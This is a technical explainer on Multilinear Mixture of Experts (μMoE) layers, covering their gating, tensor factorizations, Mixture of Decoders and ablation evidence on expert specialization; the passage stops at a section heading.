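# Multilinear Mixture of Experts (μMoE): factorized neural network layers with many specialized experts

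## What a μMoE layer is and why it uses many experts

A Multilinear Mixture of Experts (μMoE) is a neural network layer that combines the outputs of many small linear maps, called "experts", in proportions that depend on the input. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (NeurIPS 2024) to make networks easier to interpret and edit. Their central claim is that the experts in a layer become more specialized as their number grows. They also report that manually editing the experts' outputs can reduce demographic bias in an image classifier, and that networks of roughly 100 million parameters perform about as well with μMoE layers as with ordinary layers of the same size. Storing the experts' weights in factorized form reduces the memory and computation the layer needs. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, called the layer MMoE. The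 similarly named *μ-MoE* (Koike-Akino, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes an unrelated method that prunes language models by treating every single weight as a "micro-expert".

### Dense layers and mixtures of experts

An ordinary, or dense, layer multiplies every input vector by the same weight matrix. Dense layers often come in pairs with a simple nonlinear function between them, forming a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each coordinate of the vector between the two layers is a neuron. A network would be easier to understand if each neuron represented one concept, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them in nearly orthogonal directions, so each neuron helps represent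 many concepts.

A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces a dense layer or block with N sub-networks and a gate. The gate computes a weight for each expert from the current input, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. In a dense MoE, every expert runs on every input, so computation grows in proportion to N. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, avoided this growth with a sparse gate, which keeps the k highest scores, sets all other weights to zero and skips those experts. In one comparison, their largest language model had 4,096 experts and ran four of them on each input. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than that of models that used a similar amount of computation. Herbst and colleagues note that sparse MoEs have since become the dominant choice for scaling up language models.

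Top-k selection is hard to train with gradient descent because it isn't differentiable everywhere. An arbitrarily small change in the scores can swap one expert for another, which makes the gradient jump. *LD-MoLE* (2025) aims to fix this with a smoother gate. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes the conventional approximation, in which only the selected experts receive updates through the gate. An expert that isn't selected therefore has little chance to recover. Shazeer and colleagues observed this problem when their gate settled on the same few experts, which then trained faster and were selected even more often. They added two penalty terms to the training objective to spread the work across experts.

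In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) also identify unstable training and "token dropping", where some parts of the input are not processed by any expert, as problems with sparse MoEs. In their image experiments, sparse MoEs performed best with a modest number of experts and became much slower once they had about a thousand.

These problems are easy to overstate. Shazeer and colleagues found the discontinuities worrying in theory but had not seen them cause problems in practice, and the spread of sparse language models suggests that the other problems are tolerable. Researchers are still working on the problem. DenseMixer, one of the methods that *ProbMoE* (2026) covers, keeps top-k selection at inference but computes every expert's output during training so that all experts receive gradients.

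### The case for many experts

Shazeer and colleagues wanted more parameters for the same computation. Oldfield and colleagues want experts that a person can understand. Their argument builds on an observation, dating back to work by Robert Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, that experts trained together tend to specialize in different parts of a task. Shazeer and colleagues also found that their experts specialized by syntax and meaning. If each expert handles one recognizable kind of input, the layer's output becomes a sum of contributions with known roles. One could then trace a biased or unsafe behavior to a few experts and correct those while leaving the rest of the network mostly unchanged.

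The number of experts matters because the fewer there are, the more each one has to cover. The μMoE paper fine-tunes its classifiers on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. If a layer with 32 experts divided the classes evenly, each expert would handle about 31 classes that might have nothing in common. A layer with 1,024 experts has enough for one per class. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in sparse language models, where the small number of experts leaves each one covering diverse and unrelated concepts.

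In the usual form, though, many experts require too much memory and computation. A single matrix with 768 inputs and 768 outputs holds about 590,000 weights, so a thousand experts hold 590 million. A dense MoE has to store and compute with all of them. Sparse routing reduces the computation but not the storage. The μMoE paper objects to both the parameter count and the top-k selection of existing MoEs. The first objection is stronger, since better training methods can lessen the problems of top-k selection but don't reduce the number of parameters. Factorization does reduce it, and also reduces the combined computation enough that the layer can do without top-k selection.

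The least certain part of the argument for using many experts is that they will specialize. A large number of experts leaves room for each to be narrow, but the training objective rewards accuracy and does not require narrow experts. Evidence from standard MoEs does not settle the question either. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites research in which their experts are often polysemantic. Specialization therefore needs to be tested on the μMoE layer itself, which is why the μMoE paper includes ablations.

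Another way to pursue the same goal is to leave the network as it is and apply a tool after training. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Sparse autoencoders are convenient because they work on models that are already trained. But covering a whole model means training an autoencoder for every layer, which takes a lot of compute, and the reconstructed activations lose information.

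Park and colleagues measured that loss on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 0.571 to 0.473 when autoencoder reconstructions replaced the MLP outputs, and to 0.337 when they replaced the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The test somewhat overstates the problem for researchers who only want to inspect the dictionary, because they can leave the original activations in place. The loss matters more to those who want to change the model's behavior through the reconstruction.

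An architecture with interpretable parts has no such gap, because the experts themselves perform the computation. However, somebody must train the network, or at least the new layer, in that form, and accuracy may suffer. The larger of Park and colleagues' better-performing models, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 0.511 on the same benchmarks, compared with 0.520 for a conventional 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data.

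### The forward pass

Suppose the layer takes a vector z with I coordinates and returns a vector y with O coordinates. Expert n is a matrix Wₙ of size I × O, and the N matrices stacked together form the weight tensor. The gate is one further matrix, G, of size I × N. Before any factorization, the layer computes

a = φ(Gᵀz)

y = Σₙ aₙWₙᵀz

The first line computes a score for each of the N experts and converts the scores into expert coefficients, which are never negative and sum to one. In the second line, each expert multiplies the input by its own matrix, and the layer averages the results, weighted by the coefficients. Appending a 1 to the input and an extra row to each matrix gives every expert a bias as well.

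Because the experts are linear, averaging their outputs gives the same result as averaging their matrices and then multiplying once. A μMoE layer can therefore be thought of as building a new weight matrix for each input from N stored ones. "Multilinear" refers to the second line, which is linear in each of z and a when the other is fixed. The whole layer is not linear, because a depends on z.

The experts in a μMoE layer are linear, which makes them simpler than the small nonlinear networks that language models usually use as experts. To replace a full MLP block, Oldfield and colleagues use two μMoE layers with a nonlinear function between them and the same coefficients in both. They acknowledge that the unfactorized layer is not new, since it is a dense MoE with linear experts.

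The function φ is entmax, which Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, developed for language tasks such as translation. The more familiar softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so softmax can make an expert's coefficient tiny but never zero. Entmax subtracts a threshold τ and cuts off whatever falls below it:

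aⱼ = max((α − 1)sⱼ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

Here sⱼ is the score of expert j, and τ is the unique value that makes the coefficients sum to 1. The parameter α controls how readily coefficients become zero. Softmax is the limiting case α = 1, and any larger value can give exact zeros.

A toy layer with three experts shows the difference. The input is z = (2, 1), and the columns of G are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.6) and (−0.5, 1). The dot product of each column with z gives the scores 2, 1.6 and 0. Take α = 1.5, so the formula becomes max(sⱼ/2 − τ, 0)². The threshold τ is then 0.2, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Expert 1 returns its input unchanged, expert 2 swaps the two coordinates, and expert 3 multiplies everything by ten.

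| Expert | Score | Output for z = (2, 1) | Softmax coefficient | Entmax coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | (2, 1) | 0.554 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.6 | (1, 2) | 0.371 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.0 | (20, 10) | 0.075 | 0 |

With entmax the layer returns 0.64 × (2, 1) + 0.36 × (1, 2) = (1.64, 1.36). With softmax it returns about (2.98, 2.05), and half of the first coordinate comes from expert 3, which has the lowest score. Entmax gives expert 3 a weight of exactly zero, which makes the output easier to interpret because nothing expert 3 computes can affect it.

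In the same example, top-k selection with k = 1 would return (2, 1), then jump to (1, 2) as soon as the score of expert 2 exceeded that of expert 1. Entmax avoids this jump by moving gradually between the two outputs, through (1.5, 1.5) at the tie, and it lets the number of active experts vary from input to input. But it still doesn't train every expert on every input. By the gradient formula of Peters and colleagues, a small change in the score of an expert well below the threshold has no effect, so expert 3 receives no gradient through the gate here, much like an unselected expert in a sparse MoE.

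Oldfield and colleagues compared softmax and entmax in image classifiers and found that, at large expert counts, entmax consistently made experts more specialized. They attributed this to entmax's sparsity, since softmax can just as easily spread its coefficients evenly over all experts.

The layer also normalizes the scores before entmax, using batch normalization in vision models and layer normalization in language models. Batch normalization rescales each expert's score by its average and spread over a batch of inputs. In the μMoE paper's comparison, it also led to more specialized experts as their number grew. It may help explain why the layers needed no load-balancing loss, because an expert that scores high on every input loses much of that advantage, but the paper does not test this explanation. Images were spread fairly evenly over the experts in the ImageNet classifiers, though some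 experts did not reach a coefficient of 0.5 on any training image. The paper expresses little concern about these idle experts, since an extra expert adds few parameters in factorized form.

### Monet and MoE-X

Two language-model designs from 2025 have the same aim but use different methods. One is Monet, by Park and colleagues, which builds each expert from two halves. Its 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves combine into 262,144 experts per layer, so the parameter count grows with the square root of the number of experts. Park and colleagues criticize μMoE because its parameter count grows in direct proportion to the number of experts. That is correct, but each additional μMoE expert adds far fewer parameters than a full matrix would. Unlike μMoE, Monet uses extra training losses, one to spread the work evenly across experts and one to make the gate concentrate its weight on particular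 experts.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, which is designed for sparse activity more than for a huge number of experts. A sparse MoE is mathematically the same as one very wide MLP in which most neurons are off, and in the paper's experiments with models trained on chess games, wider and sparser MLPs had more interpretable neurons. MoE-X therefore uses an activation function that sets many neurons inside each expert to zero, and it routes each input to the experts that it estimates will have the fewest active neurons. This makes the single neuron its unit of interpretation, whereas in μMoE and Monet the unit is the whole expert.

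## How factorization makes thousands of experts affordable, and what it costs

Without factorization, a μMoE layer with N experts, I inputs and O outputs needs N × I × O weights. A factorized layer instead learns a few small arrays that together determine every weight. It computes its output directly from these arrays, so the full weight tensor never exists in memory. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* derives two versions of the layer, CPμMoE and TRμMoE, each from a different factorization.

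### CP factorization

The CP (canonical polyadic) factorization writes each entry of the weight tensor as a sum of R products:

wₙᵢₒ = Σᵣ U⁽¹⁾ᵣₙ U⁽²⁾ᵣᵢ U⁽³⁾ᵣₒ

The three matrices U⁽¹⁾, U⁽²⁾ and U⁽³⁾ each have R rows. Their columns stand for the experts, the inputs and the outputs respectively. The designer chooses R, the rank of the factorization. Substituting this sum into the layer's formula, y = Σₙ aₙWₙᵀz, gives

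yₒ = Σₙ Σᵢ aₙzᵢ Σᵣ U⁽¹⁾ᵣₙ U⁽²⁾ᵣᵢ U⁽³⁾ᵣₒ

Only U⁽¹⁾ depends on the expert n and only U⁽²⁾ depends on the input coordinate i, so the sums separate:

y = Σᵣ (U⁽²⁾z)ᵣ (U⁽¹⁾a)ᵣ uᵣ⁽³⁾

Here uᵣ⁽³⁾ is row r of U⁽³⁾. The layer computes R numbers from the input and R from the expert coefficients, multiplies them in pairs, and uses the products to weight R output vectors. It uses each parameter once, so the parameters and the multiplications both fall from NIO to R(N + I + O). Each additional expert now adds R parameters and R multiplications, instead of IO of each.

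The formula also shows what an expert has become. Expert n on its own is

Wₙ = Σᵣ U⁽¹⁾ᵣₙ uᵣ⁽²⁾(uᵣ⁽³⁾)ᵀ

Each term uᵣ⁽²⁾(uᵣ⁽³⁾)ᵀ is a rank-one map, which takes the input's component along one direction and outputs it along another. All the experts share the same R maps and differ only in how they scale them, so the only parameters specific to an expert are its column of R scales. Setting that column to zero removes the expert without affecting the others, but changing a shared map changes every expert that uses it.

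The three-expert toy layer from the previous section happens to have an exact CP form with R = 2, so each expert is a weighted sum of two shared maps. The first map adds the two input coordinates and writes the sum to both outputs. The second subtracts the second coordinate from the first, then writes the difference to the first output and its negative to the second output. Expert 1, which returns its input, weights the maps by 0.5 and 0.5. Expert 2, which swaps the coordinates, uses 0.5 and −0.5, and expert 3, which multiplies by ten, uses 5 and 5. For z = (2, 1), the sum is 3 and the difference is 1. The entmax coefficients 0.64, 0.36 and 0 combine the experts' weights into 0.5 and 0.14, so the output is 3 × 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1 × 0.14 × (1, −1) = (1.64, 1.36), as before.

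Factorization saves nothing at this size, since it replaces 12 numbers with 14, but it helps in larger layers. For 512 experts with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the μMoE paper measured 1.4 million operations with the CP formula and 155.1 billion when the code first rebuilt the full tensor, almost all of them from the rebuilding. If the 512 expert matrices were already built, applying them would still take about 302 million operations, roughly 200 times as many as the CP formula. Cheng, Xu and colleagues note in *IntBMoE* (2026) that the μMoE layer avoids both building the full tensor and evaluating the experts separately.

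### Trading rank for experts

Each expert in a CPμMoE is a weighted sum of the same R rank-one maps, so its outputs span at most R dimensions. Mixtures of experts have the same limit because they combine the same maps. If the number of parameters is fixed, adding experts requires lowering R, which makes each expert less expressive.

The tensor ring (TR) factorization eases this trade-off. It gives each expert a small R₁ × R₂ matrix, each input coordinate an R₂ × R₃ matrix, and each output coordinate an R₃ × R₁ matrix. Multiplying the three matrices in that order and summing the diagonal of the result gives a weight. To compute its output, the layer sums the expert matrices weighted by the expert coefficients, sums the input matrices weighted by the entries of z, and multiplies the two sums. It then multiplies the result by each output matrix and sums the diagonal to get that output coordinate.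 The factorization has R₁NR₂ + R₂IR₃ + R₃OR₁ parameters. An expert's rank can reach R₃ times the smaller of R₁ and R₂, as long as that doesn't exceed I or O. The μMoE paper sets R₁ = R₂ = 4, so each expert adds only 16 parameters and most of the parameter budget can go into a large R₃.

The first MLP layer in a block of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so an ordinary layer of this size has 2,359,296 weights and a rank of at most 768. The table shows how high a rank each version's experts can have with the same number of weights, not counting biases and the gate.

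| Experts | Highest expert rank, CP | Highest expert rank, TR | Numbers per expert, CP | Numbers per expert, TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 576 | 612 | 576 | 16 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 604 | 400 | 16 |
| 16,384 | 116 | 544 | 116 | 16 |

At 16,384 experts, the CP version uses about four fifths of its parameters for the experts' scales, leaving few for the maps themselves. The TR version uses about a ninth of its parameters for the experts. The μMoE paper therefore suggests CP below roughly 128 experts and TR above that.

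But the TR version trades variety among experts for its higher rank. Each expert has 16 numbers of its own, so every expert is a weighted combination of the same 16 matrices, and at most 16 experts can be linearly independent, however many the layer has. In the CP version the corresponding limit is R, which is no restriction at 256 experts. A layer with thousands of TR experts can still have thousands of different gating patterns, but these patterns select from a small range of computations.

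The gate also adds I weights for every expert. With 256 experts in the GPT-2 example, the gate, which the two layers of a block share, has about 197,000 weights. With 16,384 experts it would have 12.6 million, more than five times the layer's parameter budget. In the paper's experiments with CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, a μMoE replaces a final layer of 769,000 parameters. With 512 experts, the gate takes up about half of that total, and the highest possible expert rank falls to 165 for CP and 208 for TR.

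Hierarchical μMoEs reduce both requirements by giving the weight tensor several expert dimensions, or levels, each with its own small gate. Each expert corresponds to one choice per level, and its coefficient is the product of the coefficients for those choices. In one CLIP experiment, levels of 128, 4, 4 and 4 made 8,192 experts with 1.08 million parameters, where a single-level CPμMoE would have needed 11.4 million and a conventional MoE 6.3 billion. Accuracy barely changed from the 128-expert version (73.82% against 73.78%). However, the 8,192 coefficients all come from 140 gate scores, so the experts can't switch on and off independently.

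### Measured cost and accuracy

Factorization greatly reduces storage. A GPT-2 model with 256 experts in every block has 57.0 million MLP parameters in the CP version and 57.4 million in the TR version, compared with 14.5 billion for conventional dense or sparse experts. The μMoE paper also measured peak memory and the time to process a single input, using 128 experts and μMoE layers with as many parameters as the linear layer.

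| Layer | Peak memory (MB) | Time per input (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 12.07 | 0.01 |
| CPμMoE | 14.02 | 1.05 |
| TRμMoE | 15.87 | 0.94 |
| Dense MoE | 390.17 | 1.17 |
| Sparse MoE | 765.19 | 0.80 |

Both μMoEs use only slightly more memory than the linear layer, but they take about 100 times as long and are also slower than the sparse MoE. Layers with matched parameter counts perform a similar number of multiplications, so the extra time more likely comes from computing the gate and from splitting the work into several small steps, which GPUs handle inefficiently. The gap might narrow with large batches, but this test used only single inputs.

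Accuracy fell little, if at all, in three comparisons at matched parameter counts. These used MLP-Mixer (an image classifier built from MLPs) trained on ImageNet, GPT-2 trained on web text, and CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet with a μMoE as its final layer.

| Layers | MLP-Mixer accuracy (%) | GPT-2 loss (lower is better) | CLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.31 | 2.876 | 77.99 |
| CPμMoE | 71.29 | 2.893 | 78.07 |
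| TRμMoE | 71.26 | 2.886 | 78.71 |

The μMoEs did better on images and slightly worse on text, where the CP version's loss corresponds to about 1.7% higher perplexity. The paper lists only one random seed for each setup, so the smaller differences may be noise.

These results cover models of about 100 million parameters or fewer, with 64 experts per block in MLP-Mixer and 256 in GPT-2. In the worked example, the CP version can keep three quarters of the full rank at 256 experts but only about half at 2,048. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about accuracy in language models with thousands of experts. The CLIP experiments are more reassuring about low rank, because μMoE final layers beat the linear layer at every expert count in the paper's sweep, including the one that limited CP experts to rank 165. However, those experiments tested μMoE only in the final classification layer,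 which is a small part of a network.

### Is low rank a safe assumption?

The μMoE paper tests the assumption more directly on an ordinary trained MLP-Mixer. It uses singular value decomposition to split each MLP weight matrix into rank-one parts ordered by size, then discards the smallest ones. Discarding half of the parts in every matrix barely affected accuracy. The paper also cites research on language models in which the same operation sometimes improved performance.

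It doesn't always work so well on language models. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) tested LASER, the method from that research, on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. A saving of about 14% raised perplexity by 8 points. They also examined a matrix in Llama 2 7B that contains a "super-weight", a single number on which the model's performance depends heavily. Recovering that number took a rank of at least 1,500, and recovering all the weights they identified as critical took nearly the full rank. Such weights contribute little to a matrix's overall magnitude, so a method that keeps the largest components tends to lose them.

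The most relevant evidence comes from *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by μMoE's first author. The researchers trained μMoEs to imitate the MLP layers of existing language models, then replaced the original layers with them. With the parameter count and the number of active experts held constant, the μMoEs preserved the models' performance well when the experts were close to full rank, but performance dropped notably as the rank fell.

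Even so, the μMoEs did far better than transcoders, the usual tool for this job. A transcoder is a very wide MLP that imitates the original layer while keeping only a few of its hidden neurons active. With K active neurons, its output is a combination of only K fixed vectors. Each active expert in a μMoE contributes a linear map, so even a low-rank expert can express much more than a neuron.

### Mixture of Decoders

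Oldfield and colleagues responded to the rank problem with a new layer, the Mixture of Decoders (MxD). It keeps the usual first half of an MLP, which turns the input into a vector of hidden units z, and replaces the second half, the decoder, with a mixture of experts. Each expert has the form

Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

D is a decoder matrix that all the experts share, and diag(cₙ) is a diagonal matrix that rescales each output coordinate by a number specific to expert n. If none of those numbers is zero, the diagonal matrix is invertible and multiplying by it doesn't change rank, so every expert has the same rank as D. In the trained models, the experts' average rank was 99% of the maximum.

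The forward pass again takes little compute. The layer computes Cᵀa and Dᵀz, where the rows of C are the vectors cₙ, and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. With H hidden units, the mixture has O × (N + H) parameters. In the notation used earlier, MxD is a CP factorization with R = O in which U⁽³⁾ is the identity matrix. Its experts have full rank but are far from independent, since each one can only rescale the output coordinates of the same matrix D.

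This design fits 86,015 experts into one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. The layer has 604 million parameters, the same as the transcoder in the comparison, while a conventional sparse MoE with as many experts would need 2.16 trillion. But MxD layers are still larger than the ones they replace. In GPT-2, an MxD has 37.7 million parameters, about eight times as many as the 4.7 million in the original MLP. So the MxD results don't show that this many full-rank experts would fit within the parameter count of an ordinary layer, as the μMoE experiments required. MxD also returns to top-k selection, which μMoE was meant to avoid.

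Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers across four language models, including both MxDs and the alternatives. At every level of sparsity in the main experiments, the models lost less performance with MxDs than with transcoders or skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. When few units were active, the MxDs' reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than that of transcoders. Text generated with MxDs also stayed closer to the original model's.

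The researchers then checked whether MxDs sacrificed interpretability to achieve this accuracy. In 24 probing tasks, they measured how well a single expert's activation predicted a property of a text, such as its language or the topic of a news article. MxDs were competitive with the alternatives. On ten harder tasks about personal facts, such as someone's occupation, MxDs did slightly worse on average.

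As a causal test, the researchers amplified each of the first 100 experts in turn and had the model continue the prompt "Let's talk about". Two other language models rated how much the continuations shared a theme and how fluent they were. MxDs again scored about as well as transcoders. MxDs therefore improve on transcoders in fidelity and are about as interpretable.

Although not designed to, MxDs tended to send every token through the same expert, which performed a common base computation while the other active experts handled what was specific to the token. Randomly varying the number of active experts during training largely prevented this but slightly reduced accuracy. The experiments only cover models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the large gate still adds overhead at inference.

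### Compressing experts that are already trained

Factorization assumes that experts have a lot in common. Researchers can check this in large conventional MoEs, whose experts are trained without that constraint. Zagitov and colleagues compared two compression methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 128 experts per layer. TD-MoE stacks the experts into a tensor and uses Tucker factorization to compress the expert, input and output dimensions together. (μMoE layers don't use Tucker because high-rank experts would require too many parameters.) MoBE gives each expert its own matrix and multiplies it by a mixture of matrices that all experts share. MoBE stayed close to the original model's performance, while TD-MoE degraded it substantially.

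A second experiment tested the effect of compressing the expert dimension in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. The researchers either kept 32 independent expert directions or cut them to 20 and used the saved parameters for the input and output dimensions. Cutting them gave worse results on every benchmark. The experts in Qwen3 also had little redundancy. In one middle layer, the fitted curve implies that the hundredth-largest singular value along the expert dimension is still about 83% of the largest, so no small set of directions captures most of the differences between experts.

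The 16 shared matrices of a TRμMoE look very restrictive by this standard, but compressing trained experts is a different problem from training factorized ones. Compression must reproduce weights that were learned without the constraint, whereas training a μMoE can search for weights that satisfy it from the start. Zagitov and colleagues also tried only light repair after compression, on dense models, and make no claim about what full fine-tuning could recover.

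Later work suggests that the form of sharing also matters. *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression* (Cao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate matrix for each expert, as MoBE does, but replaces MoBE's few full-rank shared matrices with many low-rank ones. A mixture of enough low-rank matrices can still have high rank. On five MoEs with 16 to 122 billion parameters, this method outperformed MoBE and methods that remove or merge experts. The choice between CP's hundreds of rank-one maps and TR's 16 richer matrices is similar, but TR had slightly lower loss in the GPT-2 models trained with factorized experts from the start.

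## Do the experts specialize? Ablation tests and later evidence

Using thousands of experts is only worthwhile if each one becomes more specialized as their number grows. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* tests this mainly on ImageNet, where class labels give a rough indication of what an expert does. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINO (the latter pretrained on unlabeled images), with CPμMoE layers of 32 to 1,024 experts. The μMoE layer either produced the class scores itself or was followed by an ordinary classification layer.

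The researchers first looked at random images for which an expert's coefficient was at least 0.5. In a CLIP model with 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256 experts, many handled only one class or one broader category. In a model with 2,048 experts, the researchers picked out a few very narrow ones, such as one for animals on top of laptops and another for animals eating corn.

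These examples show which images the gate assigns to an expert, but not whether the expert's computation helps to classify them. To test that, the researchers removed experts and measured how much worse the model classified images.

### The ablation test

For each expert n in turn, they set the matrix Wₙ to zero and left everything else unchanged, including the expert coefficients. They then compared the test accuracy on each class c before the ablation (y_c) and after it (ŷ_c):

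d_c = (y_c − ŷ_c) / y_c

A value of 1 means that the class lost all its accuracy, and 0 means that nothing changed. Removing a perfectly specialized expert would give 1 for a single class and 0 for the other 999. The polysemanticity score p is the distance from that ideal:

p = ‖d − **1**‖₂

Here **1** is a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the most affected class and 0 everywhere else. Lower scores mean more specialized experts.

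The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, with both CLIP and DINO and in both positions of the μMoE layer. The comparisons that favored entmax over softmax, and batch normalization over none, used the same score on CLIP models with a μMoE as the final layer.

### What the score can and can't show

The formula has some consequences that affect how to read this trend. The table gives the score for five hypothetical experts.

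| Effect of removing the expert | Score p |
|---|---|
| One class loses all its accuracy | 0 |
| Two classes lose half their accuracy each | 0.71 |
| One class loses 5% of its accuracy | 0.95 |
| Two classes lose all their accuracy | 1 |
| 31 classes lose all their accuracy | 5.48 |

The score depends on both how selective an expert is and how large its effect is. The expert in the third row affects only one class, yet it scores worse than the expert in the second row, which affects two. An expert with almost no effect scores close to 1. If experts became weaker but no more selective as their number grew, an average that started above 1 would fall toward 1, which would look like growing specialization.

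Plots of individual experts in the μMoE paper suggest that weakening isn't the whole explanation. The plots include only experts whose removal reduced accuracy on at least one class by half or more. In layers with more experts, removing one of these generally harmed fewer classes, and harmed them more severely. Some experts are therefore both strong and selective, but the plots leave out weak experts, so they don't show how common the strong ones are.

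Part of the trend also follows from dividing the classes among more experts. If the experts divide the 1,000 classes evenly and each is solely responsible for k of them, the score is √(k − 1), which is about 5.5 with 32 experts, 1.7 with 256 and 0 with 1,000. It would fall this way even if the classes assigned to each expert had nothing in common. But a layer doesn't have to divide its work by class. If every class relied a little on many experts, removing one would do little damage to any class, whereas the plots show classes that depend almost entirely on one expert.

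The average leaves out experts whose removal changes nothing, which is reasonable because they have no measurable role to classify. But this means the average could improve while the share of useful experts shrank.

The ablation is also harder to interpret because it doesn't rescale the remaining coefficients. Suppose the μMoE is the final layer and one expert has a coefficient of 1 on some image. Removing that expert leaves every class score at zero, so the model can no longer classify the image, whatever the expert computed. The test therefore partly measures how the gate sorts images, which the image examples already showed. Replacing the expert's matrix with the average of all the experts' matrices would better test whether its own weights matter.

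Oldfield and colleagues call class labels an imperfect proxy. They would prefer to test for finer features, such as a particular texture, but ImageNet has no labels for these. An expert that recognized fur would be easy to understand, but it could score poorly because removing it could reduce accuracy on dozens of animal classes. The researchers also note that the test covers only ImageNet's test images, not unfamiliar kinds of input.

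The ImageNet results are good evidence that larger μMoE layers contain experts that particular classes depend on, but weaker evidence about how much more specialized the typical expert becomes as layers grow.

### Experts in MLP-Mixer and GPT-2

The evidence from networks with μMoE layers throughout is only qualitative. In the MLP-Mixer, Oldfield and colleagues looked at the image patches on which each expert had its highest coefficients. In early layers, each expert's patches had similar colors, shapes and textures. In later layers, the patches often looked less alike but came from images of similar objects, such as animals. The researchers showed the first experts in numerical order, which avoids selecting only the clearest examples. But an expert's top patches can look coherent even if it also handles many unrelated inputs with lower coefficients.

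For GPT-2 with 256 experts per block, the researchers generated a million short texts and recorded which tokens used each expert most. One hand-picked expert in layer 5 responded to compound adjectives, and another to equality and comparison operators in code and scientific writing. The paper also shows the layer's first twelve experts, which were not hand-picked. These had clear themes, but some also responded to unrelated text. The researchers consider this a sign of some polysemanticity, which they expected given the variety of web text.

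They also tried to steer a larger GPT-2 with 2,048 experts per layer. For each of four chosen experts, they added a vector representing the center of that expert's cluster of inputs to every token's activations before the μMoE layer. Depending on the expert, the model continued the prompt "The biggest issue of today's world is" with text about weather and climate, police violence, programming or foreign politics.

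The researchers chose these four experts by hand and report that many others did not steer the text as interpretably. The added vector also changes the layer's input as well as the choice of expert, so every active expert processes it, and the vector may carry the topic by itself. Raising only the chosen expert's coefficient would isolate that expert's contribution. The later steering test on MxD didn't rely on hand-picked experts.

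### Evidence from sparse language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine specialization in ordinary sparse MoEs. They don't test μMoE, but they cover much larger language models.

Herbst and colleagues found strong signs of specialization. They tested how well single neurons in 12 models could identify 58 concepts, and found that neurons inside MoE experts were less polysemantic than those in dense models. They then had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert in selected layers of three MoEs. A second model used the description to tell text that strongly activated the expert from text that activated other experts. Most descriptions reached an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The experts appeared to perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than cover broad subjects like biology.

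That score is less impressive than it looks because the test had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that always answering "active" would therefore have scored 0.67. They tested the same description method with 15 positive and 85 negative examples per expert and a stricter scorer. The descriptions averaged 0.38 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 on OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, while always answering "active" would have scored 0.26. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but the descriptions seem to fit an expert's strongest examples much better than its typical ones.

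Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written from descriptions of those experts. In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE runs eight experts on every token, so ranking in the top eight may show little more than that the gate selected the expert. The control, which used sentences written for other experts, is more informative. The gate didn't select the expert in 80% of those cases.

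Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so they didn't have to choose categories in advance. An MoE layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature the autoencoders found. They counted an expert as dominant if it supplied at least 20% of a feature's activation on average. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert. The experts they examined included one for Java and another for front-end web code.

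This result shows that most features depend heavily on one or two experts, but not that each expert has only one role. Each autoencoder had about a million features for 128 experts, so the average expert dominated thousands of features, which could cover many subjects. But Zhuo and colleagues found that most experts' features concentrated on a few themes.

For each expert in OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted whether the gate would select it. They then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. In the deepest layers they tested, each expert's features fell into about 11 clusters on average, whereas the features of an expert with a single subject would all fall into one. One expert responded both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

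Choosing clusters at random would give about 16.6, so the experts' features were still more related than chance. That baseline assumes clusters of equal size, though. If the sizes were unequal, random choices would fall in fewer clusters, and the experts would look less coherent by comparison. The two autoencoder studies are compatible because one expert can have many features that each belong mainly to it.

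### Evidence against specialization by subject

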